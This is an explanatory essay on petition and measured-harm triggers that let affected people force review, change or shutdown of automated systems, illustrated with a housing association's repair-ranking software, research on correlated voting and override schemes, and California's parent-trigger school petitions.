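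Panels of experts have the same weakness. If all five overseers relied on one consultant's report and always voted alike, they would wrongly stop a sound system 10 percent of the time and miss a harmful one 30 percent of the time, however many votes the rule required. Even partial dependence makes unanimity much less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

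One influential person can cause such dependence. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows her own judgement. If the leader is as likely to be right as everyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π². Suppose that each household copies the chair of the tenants' association with probability 0.1. The correlation between two households is then only 0.01, which would be hard to notice. But if the chair signs against a sound ranking, about 118 households sign, and if he doesn't, about 18 do, so his choice alone decides the petition's outcome.

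The average would reach 50 signatures if each household had only about a 3 percent chance of copying a chair who signs. Leaders have less power where the most popular option wins. Suppose people are on average 30 percentage points more likely to back the right option than any rival. A theorem that Karge uses then implies that a large group will almost certainly choose correctly as long as each member follows the leader less than about 23 percent of the time.

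Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for the effect of such dependence. If the correlation between any two of n voters is γ, they count for about as much as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. A thousand households therefore count for about 91 if the correlation is 0.01, and about ten if it is 0.1. Collecting more signatures doesn't help much once people share a source. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts an earlier result that a single highly influential source can limit a group's accuracy however large the group becomes.

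This is also an objection to treating majority rule as the solution to the unilateralist's curse. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* describes a hypothetical population in which 90 percent take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Following the majority would then mean relying on one person's judgement, while the dissenting 10 percent may have reached their view independently of one another.

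The association can't solve the problem by discouraging campaigns, because people rarely contest a system alone. Tenants with a good case may need a leaflet as much as those with a bad one. The association could require signatures from several blocks, which would make it harder for one persuasive neighbour to get a petition through, but this would shut out the 25 households if they all live in the same block.

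### What later signatures add

Petitioners usually sign one after another, and later signatories can often read what earlier ones wrote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, studied the effect of this order on Wikipedia, whose volunteers also have a rule for stopping misbehaving bots. When an editor applies to become an administrator, other editors vote publicly over about a week and usually give a short reason. The study covers 198,275 votes in 4,003 elections between 2003 and 2013. A program scored each reason for features such as specific detail, cited evidence and deferential phrases like "per above".

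Later voters deferred more and cited less evidence. The pattern remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for differences between individual voters and between elections, so it doesn't arise merely because less careful people vote late. The size of the majority therefore overstates how much independent checking took place, and a candidate with 80 votes in favour may have been thoroughly examined by only a handful of people.

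The evidence suggests that the running total did not cause this pattern, which was stronger in close elections than in landslides and disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much earlier voters had written. Voters seem to stop adding evidence when they think others have already made the relevant points. This can be sensible, and the researchers could not distinguish it from thoughtless agreement. They also did not have people check the program's scores. Elections with more deferential votes did not produce administrators who were less active or more likely to lose the role for misconduct, so there is no sign that the voters chose badly.

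Hiding the running total would therefore probably not be enough for the tenants. Chen and colleagues suggest letting voters mark whether they are adding evidence or endorsing someone else's, and showing how many did each. The association could ask signatories whether they are reporting a late repair of their own. The reviewer could then distinguish a petition with 60 signatures and 45 dated repairs from one with 60 signatures and three dated repairs. Both would still take effect, but the reviewer would know where to start.

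### Small groups and standing

A separate threshold for each block would help the 25 households. Suppose the association has 25 blocks of 40 households, the 25 harmed households are all in one block, and ten signatures from a block start a review there. The harmed households would always succeed. If the misleading leaflet raised signing to 6 percent across the estate, the chance that at least one block reached ten signatures would be about 0.2 percent.

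Setting the block threshold too low would bring back the unilateralist's curse, this time among blocks instead of people. If five signatures were enough, at least one block would reach the threshold against a sound ranking about 3 percent of the time without a campaign, and about 90 percent of the time with the leaflet. A campaign that concentrates on one block could easily reach even the threshold of ten. A block threshold also doesn't help harmed people who live far apart, such as wheelchair users or tenants who struggle to report faults in English. The association could recognise such groups in advance, but it will not think of all of them. If it lets petitioners define their own group, they can choose a definition that fits the signatures they already have.

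*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) has the same difficulty. It proposes an untested design for large online discussions in which a language model drafts statements for the group. Participants can force a statement back for reconsideration if, for example, 20 percent of the active ones object. In the paper's illustration, 12 of 200 participants argue for disability access, so they would need 28 others to join them to reach 40. Members of under-represented groups get extra challenges to the wording, nearly five per round for these 12 instead of the usual three, and one successful challenge can change a passage. The extra challenges help protect the group from being misquoted, but they don't count toward the 40 objectors needed to force reconsideration.

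Counting only "active" participants, as he does, lowers the number of signatures needed, but somebody has to decide who is active and therefore entitled to sign. If the association counted only households that had reported a repair in the past year, it would leave out tenants who had given up reporting.

Giving more people standing can be fairer, but it can also make a trigger harder to use. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three people able to take a step favour it, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. It seems wrong to ask only the three. By the same reasoning, the association might give standing to the 200 families on its waiting list. But a 5 percent threshold would then require 60 signatures instead of 50. If the waiting families rarely sign, the 25 harmed households' chance of success falls from 13 percent to about 0.1 percent. The association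 could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for the waiting list.

### Weighing complaints instead of counting them

Mushkani (2025), in *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations*, proposes a threshold that takes account of more than numbers. City planners have begun to use image generators to show what a street might look like after building work, and the pictures can stereotype some groups of residents or leave them out. Residents would report such problems together, and each report would receive a mandate score:

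M = s × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) × r × q

Here s is the severity of the harm, r is how well the people reporting it represent the population, and q is the quality of their evidence, all on a scale from 0 to 1. n is the number of people, and τ controls how quickly the effect of additional people levels off. The term in brackets is 0.63 when n equals τ and 0.95 when n is three times τ. If the score reaches a set threshold, the problem must be fixed.

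Because the formula multiplies its terms, many supporters cannot make up for a weak case. A report that scores 0.5 for each of severity, representativeness and evidence cannot exceed 0.125, no matter how many people support it. This limits what a misleading leaflet can achieve and helps small groups with serious, well-documented complaints, but the representativeness term could cancel this benefit. Mushkani suggests measuring representativeness by how closely the reporters match the make-up of the population. If the population is the whole estate, 25 households from one damp block would score badly because the harm is concentrated on them.

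He tested the score on 240 simulated reports, each with a hidden label showing whether the problem really needed fixing. At a threshold of 0.12, the score flagged 75 percent of the real problems (recall), and 93 percent of the reports it flagged were real (precision). The table converts his percentages into numbers of reports.

| Threshold | Reports acted on | Of which real | Of which unfounded | Real problems missed |
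|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 177 | 148 | 29 | 8 |
| 0.12 | 126 | 117 | 9 | 39 |
| 0.16 | 84 | 81 | 3 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 49 | 49 | 0 | 107 |

Precision was 93 percent in large part because 156 of the 240 reports, or 65 percent, were real. If only 10 percent were real and the score distinguished real from unfounded reports just as well, precision at the same threshold would drop to about 44 percent. The simulation also generated both the scores and the correct answers, so it illustrates how the threshold trades one error against the other but doesn't show that the score would work in a real city.

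Mushkani also found that adding 0.05 to every report's representativeness raised recall to 81 percent and lowered precision only slightly, to 91 percent. Because representativeness multiplies the score, increasing it raises every positive score, much as lowering the threshold would. The result is therefore little evidence for his view that rotating citizens' juries, which could make the process more representative, would be worthwhile.

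A further drawback for tenants is that a mandate score gives power to whoever marks the complaints. Anyone can check whether a petition has 50 signatures, but a complaint's success may depend on whether the marker gives it 0.4 or 0.6 for evidence. Thresholds based on measured harm, such as the ratio of late repairs, also give power to whoever does the measuring. If the association used a score, it would need to publish examples of marked complaints and let someone else do the marking.

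### Checks, withdrawals and second attempts

Somebody must check that signatories exist, have standing and have signed only once. If the landlord checks, it learns who complained and has a reason to reject doubtful signatures. An independent checker avoids both problems. Zaghouani would also use software to flag bursts of submissions and batches with suspiciously similar wording. But honest petitions often look like this, because neighbours sign the same text on the same evening. He recognises that participants need to know the criteria and be able to appeal.

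Lost signatures can matter as much as the threshold. In the example with widespread harm, 80 households sign on average and the petition almost always reaches 50. If 40 percent of the signatures are then lost because checks are too strict or signatories change their minds, the petition succeeds only about 40 percent of the time. Signatures were also disputed in California when parents petitioned to change their children's schools.

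People should be able to withdraw a signature they gave under pressure or because of a misleading leaflet. But if they can do so after the petition goes in, the landlord can see how many signatories it needs to win over and visit them one by one. One solution is to allow withdrawals only until the tenants submit the petition, except where a signatory can show fraud or intimidation. The tenants can then collect a few spare signatures to cover mistakes.

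Repeat petitions help both sides of a dispute about the software. If the 25 badly harmed households could try every quarter, and their neighbours decided afresh each time, the households' chance of succeeding at least once in a year would rise from 13 to 42 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a neighbour who refused in March will probably refuse in June. The campaigners with the leaflet, who already succeed 92 percent of the time, would almost certainly succeed by their second attempt. Frequent attempts also have drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues note that even when people can undo a step, those who disagree may waste resources on a tug-of-war. A repair service that switched between the software and the fallback every few months would serve nobody well.

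The association could therefore make tenants wait a year before repeating a failed petition on the same grounds, but waive the wait if they bring new evidence, such as another quarter of late repairs. The 25 households could then petition again as soon as they had recorded more late repairs, but reprinting the leaflet would not exempt them from the wait.

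## Fixed lists of remedies

Once enough households have signed, the association has to act. Its petition form lists four remedies, from an independent review of the ranking to a shutdown, rather than leaving a blank space for the tenants' demand. California similarly let parents petition for one of a fixed set of changes to a failing school.

With a fixed list of remedies, signatories know what they are asking for. A petition to "fix the repairs system" would attract some tenants who want to scrap the software and others who want it to stop relying on one wrong record. The association could then choose the interpretation that was easiest to carry out and claim to have done what the tenants asked.

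A list also lets the association prepare for remedies in advance, which it could not do if tenants were free to demand anything. If a switch-off is one of the options, staff can practise sorting requests by hand before anyone petitions, and the contract with the provider can allow for it.

A specific demand is also harder to answer with a symbolic response. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents. They found a statement from the organisation responsible in about half of the incidents, but a remedy such as compensation in only 15 percent. They give the example of a New York City law that requires employers to disclose their AI hiring tools and publish audits, but not to correct the problems the audits find.

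An operator can still carry out a listed remedy in name only. The association could meet a demand to change the weights by adjusting one of them very slightly. Each remedy therefore needs a test of completion. For a change to the ranking, the association could reuse its condition for a restart, a ratio below 1.2 on last year's requests.

### What a list can get wrong

A fixed list may leave out the right remedy. If an update in June caused the delays, the quickest fix might be to restore May's version, but the association's list doesn't include that option. The list also includes no remedy for people whose repairs were already late. The association could add a fifth option, "another measure that the independent reviewer considers at least as effective", but this would bring back some of the bargaining that the list was meant to prevent.

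Whoever writes the list has power over every later petition. If the association offered only a review, all petitions would end in a report. If it offered a review and a permanent ban on software, most tenants would probably choose the review. Tenants should therefore help write the list and be able to propose additions, perhaps once a year.

Some remedies also need the provider's cooperation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which studies systems that several companies supply together, sets two conditions for redress: the necessary parties must agree to it or face effective compulsion, and it must be physically, technically and legally possible. A trigger can compel the association, but the association can't guarantee a change to the weights if only the provider can make it and the contract doesn't require the provider to do so.

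Severe options can deter people from signing. Suppose 60 households sign, of which 22 want a switch-off, 6 a restriction, 16 a change and 16 a review. Under the association's rule the most popular option wins, so the software is switched off even though 38 of the 60 wanted something milder. A tenant who only wants a review might foresee this and refuse to sign.

The association could instead rank the remedies by severity and adopt the most severe one for which a majority wants that remedy or a stronger one. Only 28 households want at least a restriction, but 44 want at least a change, so the association would change the software. This assumes that households in favour of a switch-off would rather have a change than a review.

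### Reviewing the system and its past decisions

An independent review needs records above all. For each request, the reviewer must be able to see what information the software used, which version was running, how high it ranked the request and when a crew arrived. The reviewer could then determine whether the software or a shortage of plumbers caused the delays. If the software ranked requests about damp bedrooms in the older blocks highly and crews still came late, something other than the software caused those delays.

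The provider may refuse access, as Idaho did when it called its Medicaid formula a trade secret. *The urban right to AI* proposes that cities prevent this through contracts that guarantee access to data, models, logs and past documentation, allow interviews with staff, and cover any supplier whose work matters to the system. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on how American courts should treat agencies that use AI, suggests letting a court and the challengers' experts see the withheld material in confidence.

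A review disrupts the service less than the other remedies, but it exposes tenants' rent arrears and phone records to another reader. It also takes time, and the ranking keeps running in the meantime, so an operator that wants to delay may prefer a review.

Correcting past decisions is much harder. Last quarter, 30 of the 100 repairs in the older blocks ran late. At the other blocks' rate of 20 percent, only 20 would have, so the disparity accounts for about ten late repairs, but the totals don't show which ten. The association could run a corrected ranking on the old requests to see who would have moved up, then inspect those homes for damage and pay compensation. Sending crews back to every home in the older blocks would delay current repairs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* raises a similar concern about courts cancelling an agency's AI-assisted decisions in bulk, which may be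 impractical or harmful when the system handles a large number of claims.

The software's output can also contaminate the records. In *AI Debris*, a study of what failed AI systems leave behind, Frimpong (2026) warns that organisations store scores and classifications as if they were facts, and that these influence later decisions. If the association filed old damp complaints as "low priority" because the software had labelled them that way, a new model trained on these files could learn to give similar complaints low priority. Someone therefore has to correct the labels before anyone retrains the software.

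The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long correction can take. A parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. According to government reports in 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. By then more than 1,600 children had been taken from their homes, which compensation cannot undo.

### Changing the software or going back

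The simplest option is to change a rule or a weight. For example, the association might stop the software from using a building's age. But the ranking may hardly change if other information, such as the boiler model, indicates the building's age. And because the number of repair crews stays the same, every request that moves up the list pushes others down.

A new version can be better on average and still fail people whom the old one served well, such as a tenant whose leak it now misjudges. Suppose the old software correctly sorted 850 of 1,000 requests into urgent and ordinary, and the new one sorts 900 correctly. The new version may have corrected 90 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. Engineers call these new mistakes "negative flips", and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that they can disrupt later steps in the work even when average performance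 improves.

The association may have no reliable way to predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs on language models that answered multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and found none that consistently predicted which answers would get worse after an update. The association would therefore have to run both versions on the same requests and compare the results. It could do this first on old requests, then for a few weeks on new ones while crews still follow the old ranking.

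Going back to an earlier version only works if the association or provider has kept that version, its settings and a way to feed it current data. Even then, it may not fully restore performance if conditions have changed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI agents that control a physical body. When disturbances such as noisy sensors or delayed movements began after an upgrade, returning to the previous version succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts, and performance recovered only in part.

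The association can't infer much about its own chances from the 80 percent figure, because that figure is for robots and its own system is a housing database. The more basic problem is that restoring an earlier version helps only if that version didn't have the fault. If the software has underserved the older blocks since its first day, tenants have no good version to restore.

### Limiting the software or retiring it

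A restriction keeps the software in use only where it works. This requires a clear boundary, staff to handle whatever falls outside it, and a check that nobody quietly extends the software's role again. The association's own restriction is seriously flawed because it would leave the software to decide non-urgent repairs, which probably include most damp bedrooms. Tenants with burst pipes would gain a human decision, but nothing would change for those who had petitioned about damp. Restricting the software to the newer blocks would suit them better, although the association would have to run two procedures side by side.

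Another option is for the software to suggest a ranking and staff to make the decision. Staff then need time to read each request, authority to depart from the ranking and some information that the software lacks. A dispatcher with 60 requests to sort before nine o'clock will probably accept the suggested order. Frimpong cites research showing that people can trust a machine's output too much, even when it is wrong. The association could record how often staff change the order, since a dispatcher who never changes it adds little. It could also ask dispatchers to judge a sample of requests before they see the ranking.

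Operators also use the word "advisory" to deflect blame. Pi and colleagues report that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, defended a contested algorithm by saying it only advised human decision-makers. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to accuse a pregnant woman, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". He may have been partly right, but this defence keeps the software in use and holds staff responsible for its errors. Human decisions can also be unfair, and Arkansas defended its home-care formula by arguing that human assessors were prone to favouritism.

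Retiring a system means switching it off with no plan to restart it. The fallback has to work permanently, and the association must be able to leave its provider. Tran lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve for an essential service: rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing login and monitoring systems, and retraining staff. *The urban right to AI* proposes putting the conditions for ending a system and disposing of its data into the original contract, when a city has more bargaining power than it will later.

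The old system can also keep affecting decisions after it is removed. Staff may have lost the skill of judging a request, and their forms and routines may still follow the software's categories. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawal that includes preserving a record of past decisions, reviewing what went wrong, compensating people and naming someone who remains responsible. He admits that evidence about lasting effects is often limited. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs, but nobody outside the company knows whether its recruiters continued to judge candidates in any of the ways the tool did.

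### Triggers based on measured harm

A household that invokes the association's quarterly figures avoids the work of collecting signatures, but the measurement can mislead.

Even with the limit at 1.5, chance alone will sometimes trigger the rule. Suppose one repair in five is late everywhere, and the older and newer blocks file 100 and 300 requests a quarter as before. The ratio will reach 1.5 in about 3 percent of quarters, so about one year in eight will have at least one false alarm. False alarms would be more frequent if the association also compared tenants by age, language and disability.

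*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that allows for repeated checks and many groups. It compares a group's share of complaints with its share of the people who use the system. The older blocks file a quarter of all repair requests. If the association tested whether they were over-represented by a factor of 1.5, the test would raise an alarm once there was strong evidence that they made up more than 37.5 percent of complaints. The required margin depends on the number of complaints received and groups tested, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

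Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. It identified men aged 18 to 29 as over-represented after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the factor. The test used past data, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

Guarding against false alarms takes time. Suppose half of all complaints came from the older blocks, and the association tested only that group with a 10 percent limit on false alarms. The alarm would need about 230 complaints under the stricter of the paper's two simpler formulas. At 90 complaints a quarter, that would take more than seven months, and a petition could be much faster. The test also takes longer to detect the same relative harm in a smaller group, such as 25 households in one damp block.

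The result also depends on how readily each group complains. If tenants in the older blocks complain 25 percent more readily than average about the same problem, a share of complaints 1.75 times their share of requests implies at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average harm. If they complain half as readily as average, their share of complaints would match their share of requests even if they suffered twice the average harm. Dai and colleagues say that these rates cannot be determined from reports alone.

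A poorly chosen baseline can also hide harm. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a rule that automatically restored the previous version of a robot's software whenever performance fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds. The researchers planted three faults in each of four runs. The rule caught all of them in three runs and none in the fourth, where every drop stayed within 15 percent. With a moving baseline like this, the association's share of punctual repairs could fall by 7 percent every quarter, ending the year about 25 percent lower, without triggering the rule. A fixed baseline, such as the year before the software arrived, would reveal the decline.

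### The Right-to-Override

Mushkani's proposal for power grids, heating and traffic lights combines measured harm with tested fallbacks. It has three kinds of stop, each with different conditions.

| Level | Who acts | When | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | Designated city controller | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses its limit | 72 hours |
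| Civic board hold | Standing board with community representation | The effects are material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

The engineer may act before the evidence is complete but must record the stop for review. A hold by the board requires public notice and a plan to reduce the harm.

The main measure is the disparity ratio that the housing association borrowed, with a default limit of 1.2. Mushkani adds limits for dangerous events (a predicted rate of one in 10,000 per hour), for loss of access (30 minutes in a day) and for service quality, which each city would define. A program then applies the limits in a loop:

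1. The automated controller proposes its next action, and the program calculates the measures.
2. If they are all within their limits, the action goes ahead.
3. If any measure crosses its limit, the program determines the level, records the evidence, notifies the people concerned and switches to the fallback for that level.
4. A timer starts, and a review begins.

As written, the loop switches to the fallback automatically, but the accompanying policy requires the controller or the board to decide on the two longer stops. A city would have to choose between an automatic safeguard and one that depends on officials.

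Under the fallbacks, power cuts rotate between areas with a cap on disparity, and clinics and lifts keep their supply. Occupied buildings stay between 20 and 24 °C, and heating is not reduced at night while older people or other protected users are present. Traffic lights return to fixed timings that let pedestrians cross in every cycle. Before the city relies on the system, staff and community groups rehearse the procedure, and the automated controller runs for a trial period without controlling anything.

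Mushkani also offers a proof that the power fallback keeps disparity within the cap over any period if it does so at every moment, but this is not generally true. Suppose a morning cut takes 10 percent of everyone's electricity and an evening cut takes 50 percent, so the ratio is 1 each time. Protected customers need 10 units in the morning and 90 in the evening, while the others need 90 and 10. Over the day, protected customers lose 46 of their 100 units and the others lose 14, a ratio of about 3.3. The guarantee holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls together. Otherwise the city must also check the running total.

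### What the simulations show

Mushkani simulated each kind of system with and without the override.

| Simulation | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| | Energy cut, protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| | Energy cut, other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Heating | Hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 |
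| | Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |

In the power simulation, the protected customers have medical or accessibility needs, and the total cut is the same in both cases. A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups lost the same share of their electricity. With the override, the ratio is 0.69, so the other customers now lose a larger share than the protected ones. Their ratio is 1 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.45, which would exceed the limit of 1.2 if the rule protected them too.

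A city may have good reasons to cut less power to someone who depends on a breathing machine. But that policy gives one group priority, and the city should choose it openly instead of describing it as a reduction in disparity. The same applies to the association. If a new ranking made repairs late 1.45 times as often in the newer blocks as in the older ones, tenants in the newer blocks could reasonably start their own petition.

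The heating override removed both hours of discomfort and used 77 extra kilowatt-hours, about 1 percent of the building's energy use that day, which seems a small increase. In the traffic case, pedestrians waited 48.2 seconds less on average and vehicles waited 6 seconds more, so total waiting time would rise if there were more than about eight vehicles for each pedestrian.

All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani designed both the flaws and the fallbacks meant to correct them. His power controller, for instance, used weights that put protected customers at a disadvantage. The simulations therefore show that the fallbacks can work as intended under plausible conditions, but not how often real sensors would raise false alarms, whether engineers would dare to use the stop, or whether anyone would abuse it. Mushkani says that real use would need calibration and protection against strategic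 overrides.

The simulations also don't test who should have the power to override. A city that built the same fairness caps and pedestrian crossings into its normal software would get the same results without giving residents any new right. If the fallback is fairer with so little downside, the city should ask why it doesn't normally run the system that way.

### Who can set it off

Under the Right-to-Override proposal, any resident may file a request, but no number of requests obliges the city controller or the board to act. In the heating simulation, staff rather than residents tell the system that older people are still in the building. The proposal gives residents some representation on the board, but it isn't a stakeholder trigger because residents don't hold the right to override.

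*The urban right to AI*, Mushkani's later doctoral thesis, comes closer. It gives residents four kinds of recourse:

- asking for a correction to inaccurate public information about the system;
- contesting a particular output and having the data behind it reviewed;
- contesting a use beyond the approved purpose and requesting a pause during the review;
- challenging the whole system when harm is systematic, which can trigger an audit, a fresh decision on whether to approve it, or a review of whether to retire it.

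In the housing association, a tenant could use the second to question her place in the ranking. She could use the third if the landlord began using the same scores to decide whose lease to renew. The households with damp walls would need the fourth. Unlike a request under the Right-to-Override, their challenge could start a formal process about the whole system.

But the process is a review with no fixed outcome. The thesis doesn't specify how many residents must join a challenge or who decides whether harm is systematic. A panel of 12 to 18 people, mostly residents chosen to reflect the population, could recommend pausing or retiring a system. A council committee would approve high-impact systems and major changes to their scope, and an independent office would hear appeals. The thesis calls for time limits on recourse but doesn't set them.

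Nobody has yet followed the scheme through a city's full cycle of purchase, use, complaint, update and retirement. The thesis notes that a city could hold every workshop and complete every audit without changing the system. To prevent this, the scheme ties each document to a decision, a responsible office and a remedy. The thesis proposes judging the scheme by whether these links change what cities buy and how they use it.

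## How a petition law with fixed remedies worked in California schools

California's Parent Empowerment Act of 2010, better known as the "parent trigger", applied to schools rather than software, but it gave stakeholders a way to force change, and people used it. If at least half the parents at a struggling public school signed a petition, they could make the school district replace staff, close the school or hand it to a charter organisation, which runs a publicly funded school independently of the district. The district was therefore equivalent to the operator of an automated system, and the parents were the stakeholders with standing.

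### What the law required

A school's eligibility for a petition depended on its test results. Under section 53300 of the California Education Code, parents could petition only if the school had spent a full year in "corrective action" (a federal status for schools that kept missing their targets), was still missing its targets, and scored below 800 on the state's Academic Performance Index, which ran from 200 to 1,000. The Act excluded schools that the state classed as persistently lowest-achieving, but section 53202 already required districts to overhaul most of those.

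Unlike the housing association, California required both signatures and measured harm, so parents at a school that scored 810 could not use the law, no matter how unhappy they were.

Section 4801 of the California Code of Regulations based the signature threshold on the number of pupils, not parents. One parent could sign for each pupil, so a parent with three children at the school could sign three times. Petitioners could also include parents at schools that normally sent their pupils on to that school, but then they needed signatures for half of the pupils at all the schools combined.

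The petition had to request a remedy from a list of five, which Reid (2013) summarises in *‘Parent Trigger’ School Faces Challenge to Deliver*.

| Remedy | What the district had to do |
|---|---|
| Turnaround | Replace the principal and half of the teachers |
| Restart | Put the school under a charter organisation or another outside manager |
| Closure | Close the school and move pupils to better ones nearby |
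| Transformation | Replace the principal and reform teaching, for example with longer hours |
| Alternative governance | Restructure the running of the school in some other major way |

The first four remedies came from Race to the Top, a federal grant programme, so they weren't designed for any particular school's complaints. A parent whose main worry was bullying would not have found a remedy for it on the list.

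The district had to carry out the parents' choice unless it explained in writing, at a public hearing, why it could not. In that case, it had to choose another remedy from the list and, under section 53301, notify the state that the alternative had "substantial promise" of improving the school. As written, the law allowed a district to overrule the parents' choice but not to leave the school as it was.

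### McKinley Elementary School

Parents at McKinley Elementary School in Compton, near Los Angeles, submitted the first petition on 7 December 2010. Parent Revolution, a non-profit organisation that had lobbied for the law, ran the campaign with paid staff and about 15 parent volunteers. They gathered signatures for 61 percent of the school's families. Parent Revolution had already chosen a charter organisation, Celerity, to take over the school, so parents could accept or reject it but not compare it with other operators.

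Some parents soon wanted to withdraw their signatures. Education Week (2010), a newspaper about American schools, reported that several felt they had signed without understanding the issues, and that one had thought the petition was about beautifying the school. Between 50 and 60 parents eventually withdrew their signatures, saying that Parent Revolution had misled them. The state board of education asked the attorney general to investigate complaints about the campaign.

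The district also pressured signatories by demanding photo identification, although the law allowed parents without legal immigration status to sign. A court stopped this practice.

The petition failed after a legal battle. Celerity opened a school in a church two blocks away, but few of its pupils came from McKinley. Support for Celerity may therefore have been weaker than the 61 percent suggests, although signing a petition to change a school is a smaller step than moving a child to a new one. Ben Austin, who then led Parent Revolution, later told Reid that the group had been too heavy-handed and should have let parents take the lead.

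### New rules for signatures

The dispute prompted the state board to write more specific rules. Youth Today, a news outlet on youth policy, reported that the rules followed months of debate and compromise among groups representing parents, teachers and school districts. They took effect in November 2011 and set limits on both sides.

Campaigners could not offer gifts, make threats or make false promises. Paid signature collectors had to disclose that they were paid, and nobody could pay them per signature. Section 4802 of the regulations required each petition to include the official description of the chosen remedy. The front page had to name any charter organisation that the petitioners had already picked and every group supporting the campaign with money or staff.

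Under Section 4802.1, the district could check signatures, but it had to make a good-faith effort to reach parents whose signatures were unclear and could not reject a valid signature on a minor technicality. The district had 40 days to return a faulty petition, and the petitioners then had 60 days to correct it. If the district did not return the petition, it had to decide on it within 45 days.

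Most of these rules would need little change to work for a petition about software. A tenant should see a full description of "restriction to non-urgent repairs" before signing a petition for it, and should know if a rival software company is paying for the leaflets. But the rule that protected parents from anyone "encouraging" them to revoke a signature went too far. Read literally, it would stop a parent who opposed the petition from trying to change a neighbour's mind. A ban on pressure from the operator would be enough.

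Under section 4802.2 of the board's rules, petitioners could name a replacement charter organisation in the petition, as at McKinley, or ask only for a restart and choose the organisation within 90 days of the district's approval. If they declined to choose, the district did. Choosing after approval lets people compare proposals, but fewer of them may take part in the choice.

### Desert Trails Elementary School

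Desert Trails, a school in Adelanto, ranked in the bottom tenth of California's schools. It had been on the federal watch list for five years and had gone through three principals in that time. According to The Hechinger Report, a non-profit education newsroom, the parents who started the campaign in 2011 wanted a principal with control over staffing and the curriculum. They planned to get one by threatening to convert the school to a charter, which they didn't want. When talks with the district failed, they petitioned for the conversion.

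They submitted the petition in January 2012, and it covered about 70 percent of the school's 666 pupils. The district returned it in February because details were missing and some parents said they had signed in error or under false pretences. In March the board rejected the petition. The board counted about 90 parents as having withdrawn and considered other signatures invalid, so the petition covered less than half of the pupils.

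In July a judge ruled that the law did not let parents revoke their signatures, and ordered the district to start looking for a charter organisation at once. The board replied that it was too late to open a new school by September. Instead it created an advisory committee of parents, teachers, officials and a community member. It named the committee the Alternative Governance Board, which was similar to the wording of the vaguest remedy on the list. In October a second judge ordered the district to let the parents convert the school for the following year.

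In the November board election, the board's president, a critic of the law, lost his seat, and a member of the parents' group won one. The new board unanimously approved the parents' choice of charter organisation in January 2013, and the new school opened in July, more than 18 months after the petition.

Only 53 parents voted on who would run the school. The petition had covered about 466 pupils, so there was roughly one vote for every nine pupils. A small group therefore decided what change would follow a petition backed by a large majority. In the housing association, the same could happen if 100 households forced the landlord to retire its software and only a dozen turned up to choose the replacement. A postal or online ballot of all the households, with a minimum turnout, would make this less likely.

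The district also kept the power to supervise the new school and renew its charter. In 2013 the school's director told parents that the school needed a good relationship with the district, and distanced it from the group that had campaigned for the change. In December 2015 the district moved to end the charter, citing unresolved concerns, and the school accused it of retaliation. The county's education board took over supervision in 2016. Whichever side was right, an operator that has lost a dispute is a poor choice as the sole judge of the replacement. The housing association's independent reviewer would avoid this problem.

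### A dispute over 12 signatures

The detailed rules of 2011 didn't stop a determined district from rejecting a petition. In January 2015, parents at Palm Lane Elementary School in Anaheim petitioned for a restart, with signatures that the district counted as covering 488 pupils. The district rejected the petition 36 days later, well within its deadline. It said it could verify signatures for only 355 pupils, 12 fewer than the 367 required.

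According to the California Court of Appeal (2017), the district had the signatures checked by a temporary employee with no training in the law or in comparing handwriting. She telephoned parents during working hours, tried each number twice, and marked the signatures of those she could not reach as "pending". Somebody else later counted the pending signatures as invalid. The trial judge stopped recounting after finding 23 more valid signatures, which brought the total to 378. The district claimed not to know who led the petition, but the judge called this ignorance "feigned", since the petition named a contact and the former state senator who wrote the Act had offered to introduce the leaders.

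The parents won at trial in July 2015, but the district appealed and did not carry out the order. The appeal court upheld the order in April 2017, 27 months after the petition, and Education Week (2017) reported that the district could still appeal to the state's supreme court. The case strengthens the argument for an independent checker. It also shows a gap in California's deadlines, which limited the time for a decision but not the delay after a wrong one.

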